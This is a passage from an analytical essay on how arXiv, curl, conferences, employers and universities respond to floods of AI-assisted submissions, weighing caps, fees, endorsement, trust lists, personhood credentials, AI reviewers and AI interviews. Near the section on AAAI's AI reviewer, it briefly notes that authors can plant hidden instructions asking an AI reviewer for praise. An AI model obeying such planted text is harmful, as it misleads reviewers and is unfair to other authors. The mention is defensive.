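| March 2026 | more than 30,000 | Prior review for some computer science papers; endorsement for newcomers |
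| September 2026 | 40,363 | One-year ban |
| October 2026 | 42,152 | Cap of two a month |

October's total was a record. It was 4% above September's, mostly because October is a day longer. arXiv received about 1,345 papers a day in September and 1,360 in October. One month is too short to judge the cap, and nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it, but it didn't reverse the trend.

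A cap of two papers affects only people who would have submitted three or more. If everyone kept to the cap, October's papers came from at least 21,076 different submitters, and most of them may never have come near the limit. In 2025 Ginsparg told Singh that the growth was coming mainly from new submitters and that established contributors hadn't changed their habits. If that is still true, a limit per person can't do much to reduce the total, because the number of submitters is growing.

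Dietterich's point could also be right, because a few authors can take up a lot of moderators' time while submitting only a small share of the papers. Suppose 200 people each sent ten papers a month. A cap of two a month would remove 1,600 papers, only 4% of September's total. But if each of those papers took five times as long to handle as an ordinary one, moderators would save about 17% of their working time. The number of support tickets and the waiting time for good papers would be better tests of the cap than the number of submissions.

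### Taking turns

The cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to its other authors. The day after the announcement, the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) predicted that large collaborations would get around it by having different members submit. Ten colleagues who take turns can post 20 papers a month between them.

This loophole does less harm than it might seem to. The cap isn't aimed at real collaborations with 20 finished papers, and it would be odd to make their members wait. Someone working alone with a language model needs willing colleagues or extra accounts to get around the cap, and arXiv's endorsement rule makes new accounts harder to get. The cap therefore works only as well as arXiv can tell one person from another. Any institution that lets people sign up with just an email address can expect its heaviest users to open more than one account.

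arXiv could close the loophole by counting a paper against everyone named on it. That would be hard on a professor with a dozen productive students, who may be an author on several good papers in a month. It could also encourage a new kind of abuse. Sigurðsson says that arXiv has had several cases in which members posted papers without their collaboration's clearance, or outsiders named a collaboration as an author without telling it. If every named author's allowance were at stake, a stranger could use up a scientist's two places for the month by adding their name to two worthless papers.

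### Other ways to ration attempts

Caps are easier to enforce where institutions already know who is applying. Since September 2025 the US National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research, has accepted at most six applications a year from each principal investigator. That is much stricter than arXiv's limit of 24 papers a year, but a grant application takes reviewers far more time. The NIH cap is also hard to evade, because universities usually submit the applications on their researchers' behalf and reviewers consider the investigator's record, so an invented investigator would have little chance.

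IJCAI, an international AI conference, introduced a charge for extra papers in 2026. A charge is more flexible than a cap. A researcher with three excellent papers can pay to have all of them considered, whereas a limit of two would force them to hold one back. The organisers can also spend the money on reviewing. The drawback is that a well-funded laboratory can easily afford a charge that might deter a student. Charging only for extra papers reduces this problem, since people who submit a single paper pay nothing.

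Some job markets limit expressions of interest but not applications. Economists looking for their first academic job may apply to as many departments as they like, but since 2006 the American Economic Association has let each candidate send a free signal of interest to no more than two. A department that receives one knows the candidate chose it over nearly every other. A candidate can use a language model to write 200 letters that each call a department their first choice, but they still have only two signals.

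Such signals restore only part of what a cover letter used to convey. They show an employer which candidates are keen but not which are able, since a weak candidate can send two signals as easily as a strong one. They don't reduce the number of applications, although they help an employer decide which to read first. They also depend on a single organisation to run the scheme for a whole market and stop candidates from registering twice. Ordinary employers, each with their own application form, have no such organisation.

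The idea of requiring senders to do computation is much older than chatbots. In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that anyone sending an email should first have to solve a moderately hard computational puzzle specific to that message. The recipient's computer could check the answer almost instantly. If each puzzle took ten seconds, a person who sent 20 emails a day would use a little over three minutes of computer time and probably never notice. A spammer sending a million emails would need 116 computers to finish in a day.

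Making senders' computers solve a puzzle for each message could deter junk email in theory, because each email is worth so little to its sender. If one message in 100,000 leads to a $50 sale, each message is worth a twentieth of a cent, and a puzzle that uses a tenth of a cent of computing makes it unprofitable. The same might be true of machine-written comments on a government website if someone wants to post a million of them. But a grant bid or journal article may be worth much more to its sender. To deter someone who expects $20 from each attempt, the puzzle would have to use about $20 of computing. That amounts to a fee, but the money goes on electricity when it could have paid for reviewers. Someone using hijacked computers would avoid even that expense, because other people would be paying for the electricity.

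### Curl stops paying

An institution can also deter senders by reducing the reward for a submission. The curl project paid people who found security holes in its software until the end of January 2026. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project explained that the money had created "too strong incentives" to look for problems and even to invent them. By then, fewer than 5% of reports described a real vulnerability, down from more than 15%, according to a Russian news report, *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026).

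In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that invented reports were no longer a problem and that the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities was back to 15 or 16%. But reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, and the confirmed share was roughly three times as high, so the maintainers had about six times as many real vulnerabilities to deal with.

Better tools, rather than the end of the bounty, may explain why curl's bug reports improved. When a reader asked what the project had changed, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, replied that it had changed nothing and that the tools had improved. The evidence mostly supports this. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend, and they can't all have stopped paying for bugs. Losing the bounty may have discouraged some people who made up reports,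 but better tools arrived at about the same time, so the two effects can't be separated in curl's case.

The curl case shows that removing a cash prize won't necessarily reduce the number of submissions. People presumably still value the credit for finding a hole in such widely used software, and a model now does most of the searching. In May, *The pressure* (Willison, 2026) quoted Stenberg as saying that reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, more than one a day. The project refused all vulnerability reports in July to give its maintainers a rest, and reopened on 3 August. By late October, about ten reports were arriving each day, according to Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* (2026).

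The remedies in this section suit curl poorly because most of the reports it receives are now useful. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, said that AI had played some part in all of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months, and that they were typically correct but far too long. A fee might deter some of these reports, but the security holes would remain, and attackers could find them with the same tools. A limit per person would have the same drawback if one researcher found five serious holes in a month.

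Curl's maintainers have instead limited proposed code changes, which they can refuse without much harm. Since October, nobody may have more than two open at once, whether or not they used AI. Stenberg suspects that some contributors don't understand the changes their agents produce, and would rather they finished one properly before sending more. To spread the work of handling vulnerabilities, the project has since 26 October asked people to report all but the most serious ones in public, where anyone can help check and fix them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the minor ones. The maintainers also considered dismissing the least serious reports. But CVE, the international system for numbering vulnerabilities, allows appeals, so if curl refused to register a real flaw, someone else would register it.

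## The case for admitting only people who are vouched for or verified

Caps and bans both depend on knowing who the sender is. Supporters of vouching and verification would also use that knowledge to decide whom to admit. They argue that careful prose no longer suggests a careful author, so readers should look at who sent a text and who is willing to answer for that person.

When an established member vouches for a newcomer, the institution learns that somebody who knows the field thinks the newcomer belongs there. Verification, such as a passport check, shows only who the sender is.

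arXiv has always relied partly on knowing its authors. In CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026), Sigurðsson recalls that the first users were professional researchers, who held a paper back until it was ready because their colleagues would notice mistakes. An established author whose earlier papers caused no trouble can still expect the next one to pass unless something raises a concern, while newcomers get a closer look. Ginsparg told Singh that arXiv's filter was closer to "career review" than to peer review. A moderator's quick glance worked because it drew on knowledge of the authors and of the arguments going on in the subfield. When a fluent paper arrives from a stranger, the moderator has only the text.

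### arXiv's endorsement rule

Authors need an endorsement before they first submit to an arXiv subject category. Until January 2026, arXiv usually gave one automatically to anyone with an email address from a known university or research centre. These addresses were a poor guide to who was a researcher because, as Singh points out, people can also get them through alumni accounts and hospital affiliations. The chatbot that Ginsparg's son consulted advised him to register with an institutional address.

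On 21 January, arXiv stopped treating an institutional address as enough for automatic endorsement. In mathematics, according to *Math Endorsement*, authors can get it only if they have an institutional address and have claimed an earlier arXiv paper that a co-author submitted. Everyone else has to find an established author to endorse them. arXiv says it requires endorsement to check that contributors belong to the scientific community, in a way that is fair and can keep up as the server grows. It also says endorsement costs much less than peer review.

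A newcomer without automatic endorsement goes through four steps:

1. The newcomer starts a submission and chooses a category, and arXiv emails them a request to pass on.
2. They send it to an endorser, ideally a supervisor or colleague. Failing that, they can look up related papers on arXiv, where a link under each abstract shows which of the authors may endorse.
3. The endorser, who must have posted a certain number of papers in the field between three months and five years earlier, says yes or no. arXiv records a no as a negative vote.
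4. After one yes, the newcomer may submit to that category, and moderators check the paper as usual.

Endorsers should either know the newcomer or see the paper. They don't have to read it closely or confirm that it is correct, but they should refuse anyone unfamiliar with the basic facts of the field. In October 2025, Singh called for a discussion of a stricter requirement, that colleagues or co-authors vouch for the reasoning in every newcomer's first paper.

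Requiring newcomers to find someone to vouch for them can help the honest ones, even if that person looks at the paper only briefly. Some people submit worthless papers in good faith after weeks of encouragement from a chatbot. If they first have to persuade a mathematician to vouch for them, they may hear from someone who knows the subject before they post anything.

### What an endorser has to lose

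In Spence's terms, an endorsement is informative if endorsers have more to lose by approving a bad newcomer than a good one. Suppose an endorser values the right to endorse, and a good reputation with arXiv's staff, at $1,000 in total. If endorsing a careful student carries a 1% chance of losing both, the expected cost is $10, and most supervisors would do it as a favour. If endorsing a stranger with a purchased paper carries a 30% chance, the expected cost is $300, and the stranger would have to offer more than that. But if arXiv rarely traces bad papers back to endorsers, the 30% might fall to 1%, and the stranger could buy an endorsement for little more than $10.

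arXiv knows who endorsed whom, so it can trace problem papers back to an endorser. If eight of the 30 people one endorser approved later posted papers with invented references, staff could examine the other 22 before anyone complained. A detector's score provides no such lead. arXiv can withdraw a newcomer's endorsement and suspend anyone's right to endorse. It can also involve employers. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that adding authors to a paper without their knowledge would generally lead to a referral to their academic institutions.

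Endorsers still risk fairly little by vouching for a bad author. arXiv keeps endorsements private, so readers don't learn who the endorser was, and the endorser's reputation among colleagues doesn't suffer. The one-year ban for unchecked AI output applies to a paper's authors, not to the person who endorsed them.

Endorsement also moves some of the work from arXiv's moderators to endorsers. arXiv asks newcomers not to email large numbers of endorsers at once, but an agent could write 100 of them a personal, well-informed request in minutes. Endorsers would then face the same problem arXiv had. Martin Monperrus, a software researcher, reports getting more requests because of generative AI. His published procedure for handling them, *ArXiv Endorsement Protocol*, requires applicants to send a complete draft and a LinkedIn profile with the site's identity badge. Monperrus skims the draft and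 runs it through an automated AI review. Endorsement of a stranger therefore depends on the text again, and partly on a model's assessment of it.

Access to physics preprints once depended on connections. Sigurðsson recalls in CERN Courier that in the 1980s the major institutes sent printed preprints only to their friends, because postage cost money. As a graduate student, he sat in a hallway waiting for a professor to finish with them. arXiv's endorsement requirement is much less restrictive, since it limits who can post but not who can read.

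### Submissions after the rule

arXiv's September submissions rose by about 26% between 2024 and 2025, and by about 55% between 2025 and 2026, even though the new endorsement rule was in force for the last eight months of that period. That looks like failure, but the rule affects only people who need a new endorsement. Authors who already had one could submit as before.

The source of the growth may also have changed. In 2025, Ginsparg thought that most of it came from new submitters. A year later, Boboris wrote that open repositories in general were seeing a sharp increase in submissions per author. If both were right, growth has shifted towards authors who can already submit, and preventing that would take a monthly cap rather than endorsement. The endorsement rule may have kept out many newcomers even though the total kept rising. Comparing the number of first-time submitters before and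 after January would test the rule much better than looking at the total.

### Referrals in hiring

An employee who refers a candidate does roughly what an endorser does, but usually has more at stake. The employee may have to work with the new hire, and the manager will remember who made the referral.

Referrals also save reading time. Suppose 250 people apply for a job and ten of them have referrals. A recruiter who spends six minutes on each application can read those ten in an hour but would need three working days to read the other 240. If one of the ten is good enough, the recruiter may never read the rest.

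An employer can come to hire mainly through referrals while still advertising jobs, so a count of closed job postings would miss the change. In *Generative AI and the era of increased gatekeeping*, Sethi describes a possible future in which people can no longer apply for public job postings, publish stories or fix bugs in open-source software unless they are well known or somebody vouches for them. Sethi expects a milder and probably temporary version. The essay's examples of tighter rules come from publishing, research and software. They show why employers might turn away applicants without referrals, but none involves an employer doing so.

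Some employers pay staff a bonus when a person they referred gets the job. This can make referrals less informative, because an employee who refers 40 strangers has 40 chances of a bonus and may lose little if most of them are unsuitable. An employer could limit the number of referrals per employee, or keep a record of how each employee's past referrals turned out. The record would do more to keep referrals informative, because careless referrals would count against the employee who made them.

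### Trust lists in open-source software

Open-source maintainers have gone further than most employers. In *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet*, Geerling reports a rise in poor AI-written pull requests (proposed code changes) across the roughly 300 projects he manages. GitHub, which hosts many projects' code, now lets maintainers turn off pull requests entirely. A trust list is less drastic because contributors can still submit changes once they are trusted.

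Mitchell Hashimoto, a programmer who posts as mitchellh, released a tool for such lists in February 2026 and uses it on Ghostty, an open-source terminal program. He explains in *Vouch* (2026) that the effort needed to understand a program used to filter out many unqualified contributors, and that AI tools have removed that barrier.

A project that uses Vouch keeps a text file of usernames. When somebody opens a pull request, Vouch looks for their name in the file and can close the request automatically if it isn't there. A maintainer can add a newcomer by replying "vouch" to them in a discussion on the project's site, or block them by replying "denounce", with a reason if the maintainer wants to give one. Projects can instead admit everyone except people a maintainer has denounced. mitchellh announced that a later release lets a project name trusted people who may vouch even without the usual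 GitHub permissions.

Vouch lets each project set its own criteria for who gets on the list. A maintainer can ask newcomers to explain what they want to change and why, and reading a paragraph takes much less time than reading thousands of lines of code. A model can write that paragraph too, but the maintainer can ask a follow-up question and can remove anyone whose first contribution is junk.

Projects can also import one another's lists, so that a contributor who has earned trust in one doesn't have to start again in the next. But if 50 projects accept each other's vouches, a bad contributor needs to convince only the most careless one to be trusted by all of them. If they also accept each other's denunciations, one maintainer with a grudge could shut somebody out of all 50. Projects therefore need to be selective about whose lists they import.

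Many of the lists are public, so other people can use them too. In *Show HN*, the developer rosslazer described a program that collects them from across GitHub and gives each user a reputation score, with vouches from popular projects counting for more. rosslazer planned to let projects use this data to approve contributors automatically. That would save maintainers work, but nobody at the project would have vouched for the people it admitted. It would also make a trusted account more valuable to a thief or a buyer, since the account might give access to hundreds of projects.

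### Researcher IDs and document checks

SocArXiv requires the person submitting a paper to have an ORCID, a permanent ID number from a free registry of researchers. The name on the ORCID record must match the name on the paper and on the author's account. SocArXiv doesn't require any further proof that the record is genuine. It admits the requirement isn't foolproof, but says it adds a step for scammers and helps moderators identify authors who use pseudonyms, which it doesn't allow.

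When SocArXiv began requiring an ORCID, a disproportionate share of its spam and AI-generated submissions came from independent scholars, many of whom didn't have one. The requirement would therefore have screened out some bad submissions at first. But spammers can register about as easily as scholars can, so the rule should become less useful as more people learn about it. SocArXiv says it may later ask for stronger evidence on the ORCID record, such as verification by an employer, which would be harder to fake and closer to having someone vouch for the author.

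Banks and other companies often ask for an identity document and a selfie or live video. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) argues that such checks are often vulnerable to AI that produces realistic photos and video. It also considers strict identity checks too intrusive for many purposes. An employee who wants to criticise their own industry in a comment on a draft regulation may say nothing if the website asks for a passport.

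### Personhood credentials

Adler and colleagues propose a digital credential that shows that its holder is a person and reveals nothing else about them. The proposal relies on the fact that AI can't pass as a person offline and, when they wrote, couldn't get around state-of-the-art cryptography. If somebody broke the particular cryptography an issuer used, the issuer would have to replace its credentials.

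An issuer must give each eligible person at most one credential. It must also be impossible to connect what a person does on one website with what they do on another, even if the websites and the issuer share all their records.

Suppose a government offers a credential to everyone with a tax number. A resident visits an office, where an official checks their documents and records that they have received their one credential. The resident's phone creates a secret key, which the government certifies without seeing. When the resident joins a forum, the phone uses the key to produce a pseudonym for that forum. It also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the forum check that the pseudonym comes from a valid credential without learning which one.

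In a simple design, the pseudonym is p = H(k, s), where k is the secret key, s is the website's name, and H is a function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The same key and website always give the same p, so if the resident tries to open a second account, the forum can recognise the pseudonym and refuse. A different website gets a p that looks unrelated.

The issuer doesn't have to be a government. Adler and colleagues would let people choose among several issuers, which might rely on official documents, social connections or biometrics, so that no single organisation controls access. But one person could get a credential from each. If a website accepted four issuers, that person could have up to four accounts, which is still far fewer than they could open with email addresses.

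Some related systems already exist. Adler and colleagues point to British Columbia's Person Credential and to the European Union's work on privacy-preserving digital wallets. World ID, launched in 2023, gives credentials to people who let a device scan their irises. National digital identity cards such as Estonia's also use cryptography, but they aren't meant to hide which cardholder is acting.

### Real people with machine-written text

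A person with a valid credential can still paste in a chatbot's answer or let an agent use the account. Adler and colleagues designed the credential to counter fake people, networks of bots, and agents that misrepresent whose goals they serve. It does not measure how much effort went into a submission. It is therefore more useful to an institution when the excess submissions come from a few senders pretending to be many than when they come from many real people.

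Defenders of verification have a good argument where one sender is pretending to be many people. A company that wants to post 10,000 comments on a draft regulation can currently use 10,000 email addresses. If the website allowed one comment per credential, the company would need credentials from 10,000 people. Renting them at $5 each would cost $50,000, and any of those people could tell a journalist. Survey companies have a similar reason to check identities, because they pay for each completed questionnaire.

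The reply is weaker when the senders are real people acting for themselves. Most of the 250 applicants for a job are probably real and want the job. A paper mill with 500 customers can put 500 real names on its papers, and some customers may have university addresses and colleagues willing to endorse them. Proof of identity would make arXiv's cap harder to evade, but it wouldn't stop 20,000 different people from submitting two papers each.

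Accountability could still discourage some of them. People who know they can't return under another name have more reason to check a paper before posting it, and people who rent out their only credential risk losing their own access. But as with arXiv's one-year ban, the threat would do little to deter someone who never planned to come back.

The same permanence makes mistakes more serious. If a magazine wrongly bans an author today, the author may be able to open another account. With one credential per person, the author couldn't do that, so the magazine would need stronger evidence before banning anyone and a proper appeals process.

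The privacy that makes these credentials attractive also limits their use in hiring. If an applicant has an agent apply to 500 employers through their separate websites, each employer sees one application under a new pseudonym and cannot tell that the applicant has applied to the other 499. To limit the total, employers would have to share a platform on which each applicant had a single pseudonym, and that platform would have a record of every job the person had applied for.

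## The case for no longer judging people by their prose

Some critics think institutions should stop trying to make writing take effort again. An institution that asks for writing usually wants either the content, such as a research result, or information about the writer, such as whether a student has understood a course. If it wants the content, it can accept machine-written text, judge it by its content, and use AI to help read it. If it wants to know about the writer, it can test the person directly instead of asking for text.

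### Help that the rich always had

In their essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders start with fairness. The rich have always been able to hire writers, so when an institution bans language models, only people who can't afford a writer lose that kind of help.

Schneier and Sanders also expect bans to fail. Capable models can run on a laptop, so nobody can withdraw them, and the two doubt that any editor or program can keep telling human prose from machine prose. They would accept help with writing but not fraud. If a model helps a bus passenger write to their representative about a cancelled route, the letter is better written, but the passenger and the complaint are still real. A lobbyist who has the same model write 1,000 letters from invented passengers is lying about who holds the opinion, and would be lying even if people had written every letter.

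An advantage of drawing the line at fraud is that fraud concerns facts, such as whether an applicant holds a degree or a passenger exists. But checking those facts can take longer than reading the prose, and may require the identity checks that supporters of verification want. The rule also doesn't limit the number of honest submissions. Schneier and Sanders accept that institutions will receive more submissions of every kind and want them to use AI to cope, though they don't expect the institutions' AI ever to win the contest outright.

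### The résumé experiment

If writing help mainly disguised weak applicants, employers would be worse off if everyone had it. *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2025) tested this on an online labour market where employers hire freelancers. Of the 480,948 people who joined in June and July 2021, before ChatGPT, a random half got a tool that underlined errors in their profiles, which serve as résumés, and suggested corrections. The study then compared people with and without the tool among the 194,700 who had written something in their profile and whose profile the platform had approved.

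About 3.1% of people without the tool found work in their first month, compared with 3.3% of those with it, an increase of 8%. People with the tool didn't apply for more jobs or ask for different pay, so the increase probably came from how employers read their profiles. Employers also rated each worker privately when a contract ended, and the average was 8.835 out of 10 for workers without the tool and 8.84 for those with it. If the tool had let weak workers imitate strong ones, employers should have given its users lower ratings.

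The ratings don't rule out that employers were slightly less satisfied with the extra workers hired. These made up only about 7% of hires in the group with the tool, so if employers had rated them a full point lower than the rest, the group's average would have fallen by about 0.07, roughly the standard error of the comparison. In the study's 2023 preprint, van Inwegen (now Wiles), Munyikwa and Horton calculated that the result would be very surprising if the extra workers had been 2.3 points worse. The tool evidently didn't lead employers to hire very poor workers, but it may have helped some slightly weaker ones.

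The researchers explain the result with a model that differs from Spence's. In Spence's model, a signal works because able people find it easier to produce. In theirs, able people find it no easier to write a clear résumé, but only they have something good to reveal. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants are able, and 20 of those 50 write clearly enough for an employer to notice their ability. The other 80 applicants look alike, and 30 of them, or 38%, are able. A writing tool then helps 20 more able applicants write clearly. The employer can now identify 40 able people, and only 10 of the remaining 60, or 17%, are able. Easier writing has given the employer more information, whereas in Spence's model it can destroy information. It also leaves weak applicants worse off, because fewer able people remain in the group the employer can't tell apart.

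This depends on weak applicants having nothing good to reveal, however well they write. The 2021 tool, which Wiles and colleagues describe as "nongenerative", couldn't change that because it only corrected what applicants had written. A language model can invent three years of experience, and the 2023 preprint predicted that more capable tools would probably "ruin" writing as a signal. The experiment is therefore good evidence for allowing AI-assisted résumés but weak evidence for ignoring who wrote them. Clear writing can still help an employer find able people if the employer can also catch applicants who lie, and Schneier and Sanders would draw the line at lying.

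### Whether the struggle matters

Many academics also defend effort because they think the struggle to write is part of what makes scholarship valuable. Ian Richardson, of Stockholm Business School, rejects this in a Times Higher Education article, *In the AI era, the human struggle can no longer be the point...* (2026). He argues that researchers who use AI still have to find a question worth asking, steer the work, check the results and stake their reputations on them. In his view, if the contribution is sound and accurately cited, how the author produced it doesn't affect its value. Richardson would define slop by its lack of information, and says journals published plenty of human-written slop long before chatbots.

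He makes an exception for new researchers, who develop their judgement by wrestling with the literature. One reader replied that experienced scholars learn this way too, because the points where they struggle in one project often lead to the next. That is a good reason for scholars to write unaided, but a weak reason for a journal to reject a sound paper by someone who didn't. The law professor Matthew Sag, in *The unwritten and the unread* (2026), compares writing to lifting heavy things, where using a machine makes sense at work but defeats the purpose in a gym. A doctoral thesis is partly meant to train its writer, but a journal article is written mostly for its results.

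Sag also discusses John McGinnis, another law professor, who argues that "unaided labor is a means, not the end." McGinnis would let legal scholars use AI extensively if they verified their material claims, acknowledged their intellectual debts and stood behind their judgements. Sag finds this approach reasonable, but points out that it doesn't reduce the demands on readers. Last year Sag read 60 to 80 submissions to two academic roundtables. Only one seemed to be pure slop, but it had become harder to spot authors who hadn't read the literature they claimed to contribute to.

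Readers also can't tell from a paper whether its author met McGinnis's conditions, as the NeurIPS chairs complained. Richardson and McGinnis can answer this objection only if institutions find an easier way to check papers' claims. *The social and cultural life of artificial intelligence (AI) slop* (So and Long, 2026) similarly argues that institutions should invest in their ability to judge quality, because filtering out synthetic text is not enough.

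### AAAI's AI reviewer

Employers already use AI to screen applications, and some government agencies use it to sort public comments. AAAI, a large AI conference, tried it in peer review for its 2026 meeting. The meeting attracted more than 30,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before, and needed over 28,000 people to review them and oversee the process. The organisers gave each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review one clearly labelled AI review, alongside at least two by people (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, 2026). The AI gave no scores or recommendations, and AAAI promised that people would make every decision (*FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program*, 2025).

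A language model checked each paper for problems in five stages, covering story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to test the mathematics and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, criticised its own draft for unsupported claims, and revised it. The whole batch took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered with donated computing credits.

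Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires, each about a single review. On average they rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest lead in spotting technical errors. But they also found the AI reviews more likely to dwell on minor issues, contain technical errors and make unhelpful suggestions. About 54% of those asked found the AI reviews useful and 20% didn't. The survey was voluntary, and authors favoured the AI more strongly than committee members did, possibly because it couldn't give them a low score.

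Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 altered papers from the previous year's conference, in which a language model had planted errors. Another model judged whether each review caught the planted error. For comparison, they ran a simpler reviewer that used a single prompt.

| Type of planted error | Caught with a single prompt | Caught by AAAI's system |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% |
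| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All types | 43% | 64% |

The system is a helpful checker, but it misses more than a third of planted errors and is weakest on significance. In their written comments, respondents complained most often that it misjudged novelty and importance. A conference that has to choose among 23,000 papers needs help judging exactly those things. The pilot also didn't save reviewers any work, since it replaced none of them, and some people found the long AI reviews tiring to read. Only 14% of the committee members who answered said that an AI review had changed their view of a paper.

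### Writing for the machine reader

Some of AAAI's respondents worried that authors would start writing for the AI. How much harm this does depends on what the AI favors. Authors who know that a model will rerun their calculations have a reason to get them right, but if it reviews papers more favorably when they confidently claim novelty, authors have a reason to make more such claims.

Authors can run their drafts through a model similar to the conference's and revise until it flags no more problems, just as they can with a detector. Passing the detector may only require rewording, but passing the AI review may require fixing a real mistake. The AI review would then become less useful for ranking papers, because most authors would have addressed its criticisms in advance, but the papers themselves might be better. Errors that both models miss would remain, as *AI-Augmented Research* warns.

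Hidden instructions are a cruder risk. ICML's organisers used them to catch reviewers who used AI, and an author could use them to ask an AI reviewer for praise. A conference can search files for hidden text, though it may not find every trick. It also helps that AAAI has its AI list strengths and weaknesses but give no score, because a person can check whether an equation is wrong much more easily than whether a paper deserves a 7.

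### Interviews in place of letters

An employer who reads a cover letter usually cares more about the applicant than the letter. Judd Kessler, a Wharton economist who has been choosing research assistants for 15 years, said in *AI killed the cover letter* (Gioino, 2026) that all of the best letters had come in the previous 12 months, so he now pays more attention to who takes his course or comes to office hours. An employer with 250 applicants can't get to know them all this way. Employers could rely on work histories instead, but people looking for a first job have little history to show.

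Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, tested AI interviews as a substitute. They advertised four technical jobs and invited all 4,323 applicants to a 30- to 40-minute conversation with an AI interviewer, which asked about relevant skills, followed up on the answers and set a short coding task. They randomly assigned the 1,108 applicants who finished either to recruiters who saw only a résumé and an automated score for it, or to recruiters who also saw a report on the interview. A hiring manager who didn't know which recruiters had seen the reports then interviewed everyone they shortlisted. Of the candidates shortlisted by recruiters who had seen the reports, 46% passed, compared with 29% of the others.

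The shortlists were small, so the true gain could be anywhere from about 1 to 34 percentage points. A second experiment, with 34,493 applications for a junior engineering job, found a gain of 20 points, with even more uncertainty. Two of the researchers are affiliated with micro1, the company that runs the interviews. Still, the study suggests a plausible reason for the gain. In the second experiment, about 21% of the applicants who finished the interview had listed at least one required skill they couldn't show any knowledge of. An independent expert who scored 60 recorded interviews agreed with the AI on 96% of such judgements. Interviews can therefore expose false claims that a language model has written up well, which is the problem the résumé experiment left open.

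About three-quarters of the people invited never finished the interview, so the effort of applying became a filter again. Aka and colleagues found that people who finished, even those who failed, were more likely to report a new job five months later than people who didn't finish, which suggests that they were keener to find one. But a tedious process can also drive away people with other options. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment with more than 3,000 applicants for American technology jobs. Requiring a recorded interview, in which applicants answer questions with no interviewer present, cut the share who continued by about 53%, compared with 20% for a live online interview. The recorded format also put off many of the best-qualified applicants.

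### What an interview costs

AI could make early interviews affordable for employers who now interview only a few finalists. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) ran an experiment with a recruitment firm filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned 70,884 applications to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test of language and analytical skills.

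Job applicants assigned to an AI interviewer received offers 9.73% of the time, compared with 8.70% for those assigned to a human, and were 17% more likely to be in the job a month later. Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report in a revised version of their paper that the people hired were no less productive. When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78% picked the AI. In the AI group, 5% ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and the system had technical problems in another 7% of interviews.

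Each AI interview costs an estimated $1.30 to $3.03, depending on the supplier. Using a human interviewer costs about $2.48 per interview at Philippine wages and $6.37 in a high-wage country. If the employer also pays $10,000 to set up the system, the cheapest AI pays for itself after about 8,500 interviews in the Philippines and about 2,000 where wages are high. The most expensive AI never pays for itself in the Philippines.

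These savings leave out the time recruiters spend reviewing interviews they didn't conduct. For remote applicants who went on to start a job, the median wait from first contact for an interview to an offer was 6.7 days in the AI group and 2.6 days in the human group. Interviews happened sooner because the AI was available at any hour, but the whole process still took slightly longer. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian says AI interviewers are currently best suited to structured jobs with many applicants.

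### Oral exams at NYU

Universities have a similar reason to question students directly. Fortune (2026) quotes Clay Shirky, a vice provost at New York University, describing instructors who feel the need to "look my students in the eye" and ask whether they know the material. At the university's Stern business school, Panos Ipeirotis noticed that students were handing in thoughtful project reports but often couldn't explain a single decision in them. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes the final exam they built in response, which 36 students took in autumn 2025 and 37 the following spring.

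An AI examiner asks each student about their own project, including why they chose particular data and what could go wrong, and then about a case from the course. Three language models from different companies grade the transcript independently, then read one another's reasoning and revise their scores. In the first group, all three gave the same score on 29% of the individual marks before revising and 74% after. This greater consistency doesn't necessarily make the grades more accurate, since the models may have adopted one another's mistakes.

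A 30-minute exam costs about $3.40 at full prices, compared with about $25 for two human graders paid $25 an hour. Writing the questions and marking scheme also took four to eight hours. Washington Square News (2026), NYU's student newspaper, reported that 70% of students thought the exam tested their understanding better, but 83% found it more stressful than a written exam and only 13% preferred it. Other universities have still adopted the system, and NYU Stern's *Viva* website lists more than 2,500 students at over 20 universities.

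### Help during a live test

A student or job applicant can also get help during a live test from a model on a second screen, which can listen to each question and suggest an answer. Ipeirotis and Rizakos argue that students can't improvise consistent answers about work they didn't do, but a student could give the model the whole project in advance. The school requires students to record themselves with a webcam, which would expose a friend in the room but might not show text on a screen beside the camera.

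Using a model this way is at least harder than pasting its output into a letter. The student has to read the answer and say it naturally while the examiner waits, then do the same for a follow-up question. The results from Aka and colleagues also suggest that cheating hadn't made AI interviews worthless. If most applicants had been reading out a model's answers, the reports should have done little to help recruiters find people who would pass a separate interview with a hiring manager. That evidence will become less reassuring as the tools get faster, and it would be weak if applicants could use the same help in both interviews.

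The surest remedy is to hold the test in a supervised room. One person can watch many students in a written exam, but Ipeirotis and Rizakos point out that a closed-book exam can't include the open-ended questions about students' own projects that made their course worthwhile. In-person oral exams can include those questions but need far more staff. With two examiners and 30 minutes per student, a course with 1,000 students would need 1,000 hours of examiners' time. An employer can shortlist candidates by remote interview and meet only the finalists in person, but a university has to examine every student.

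## How accurate the detectors are

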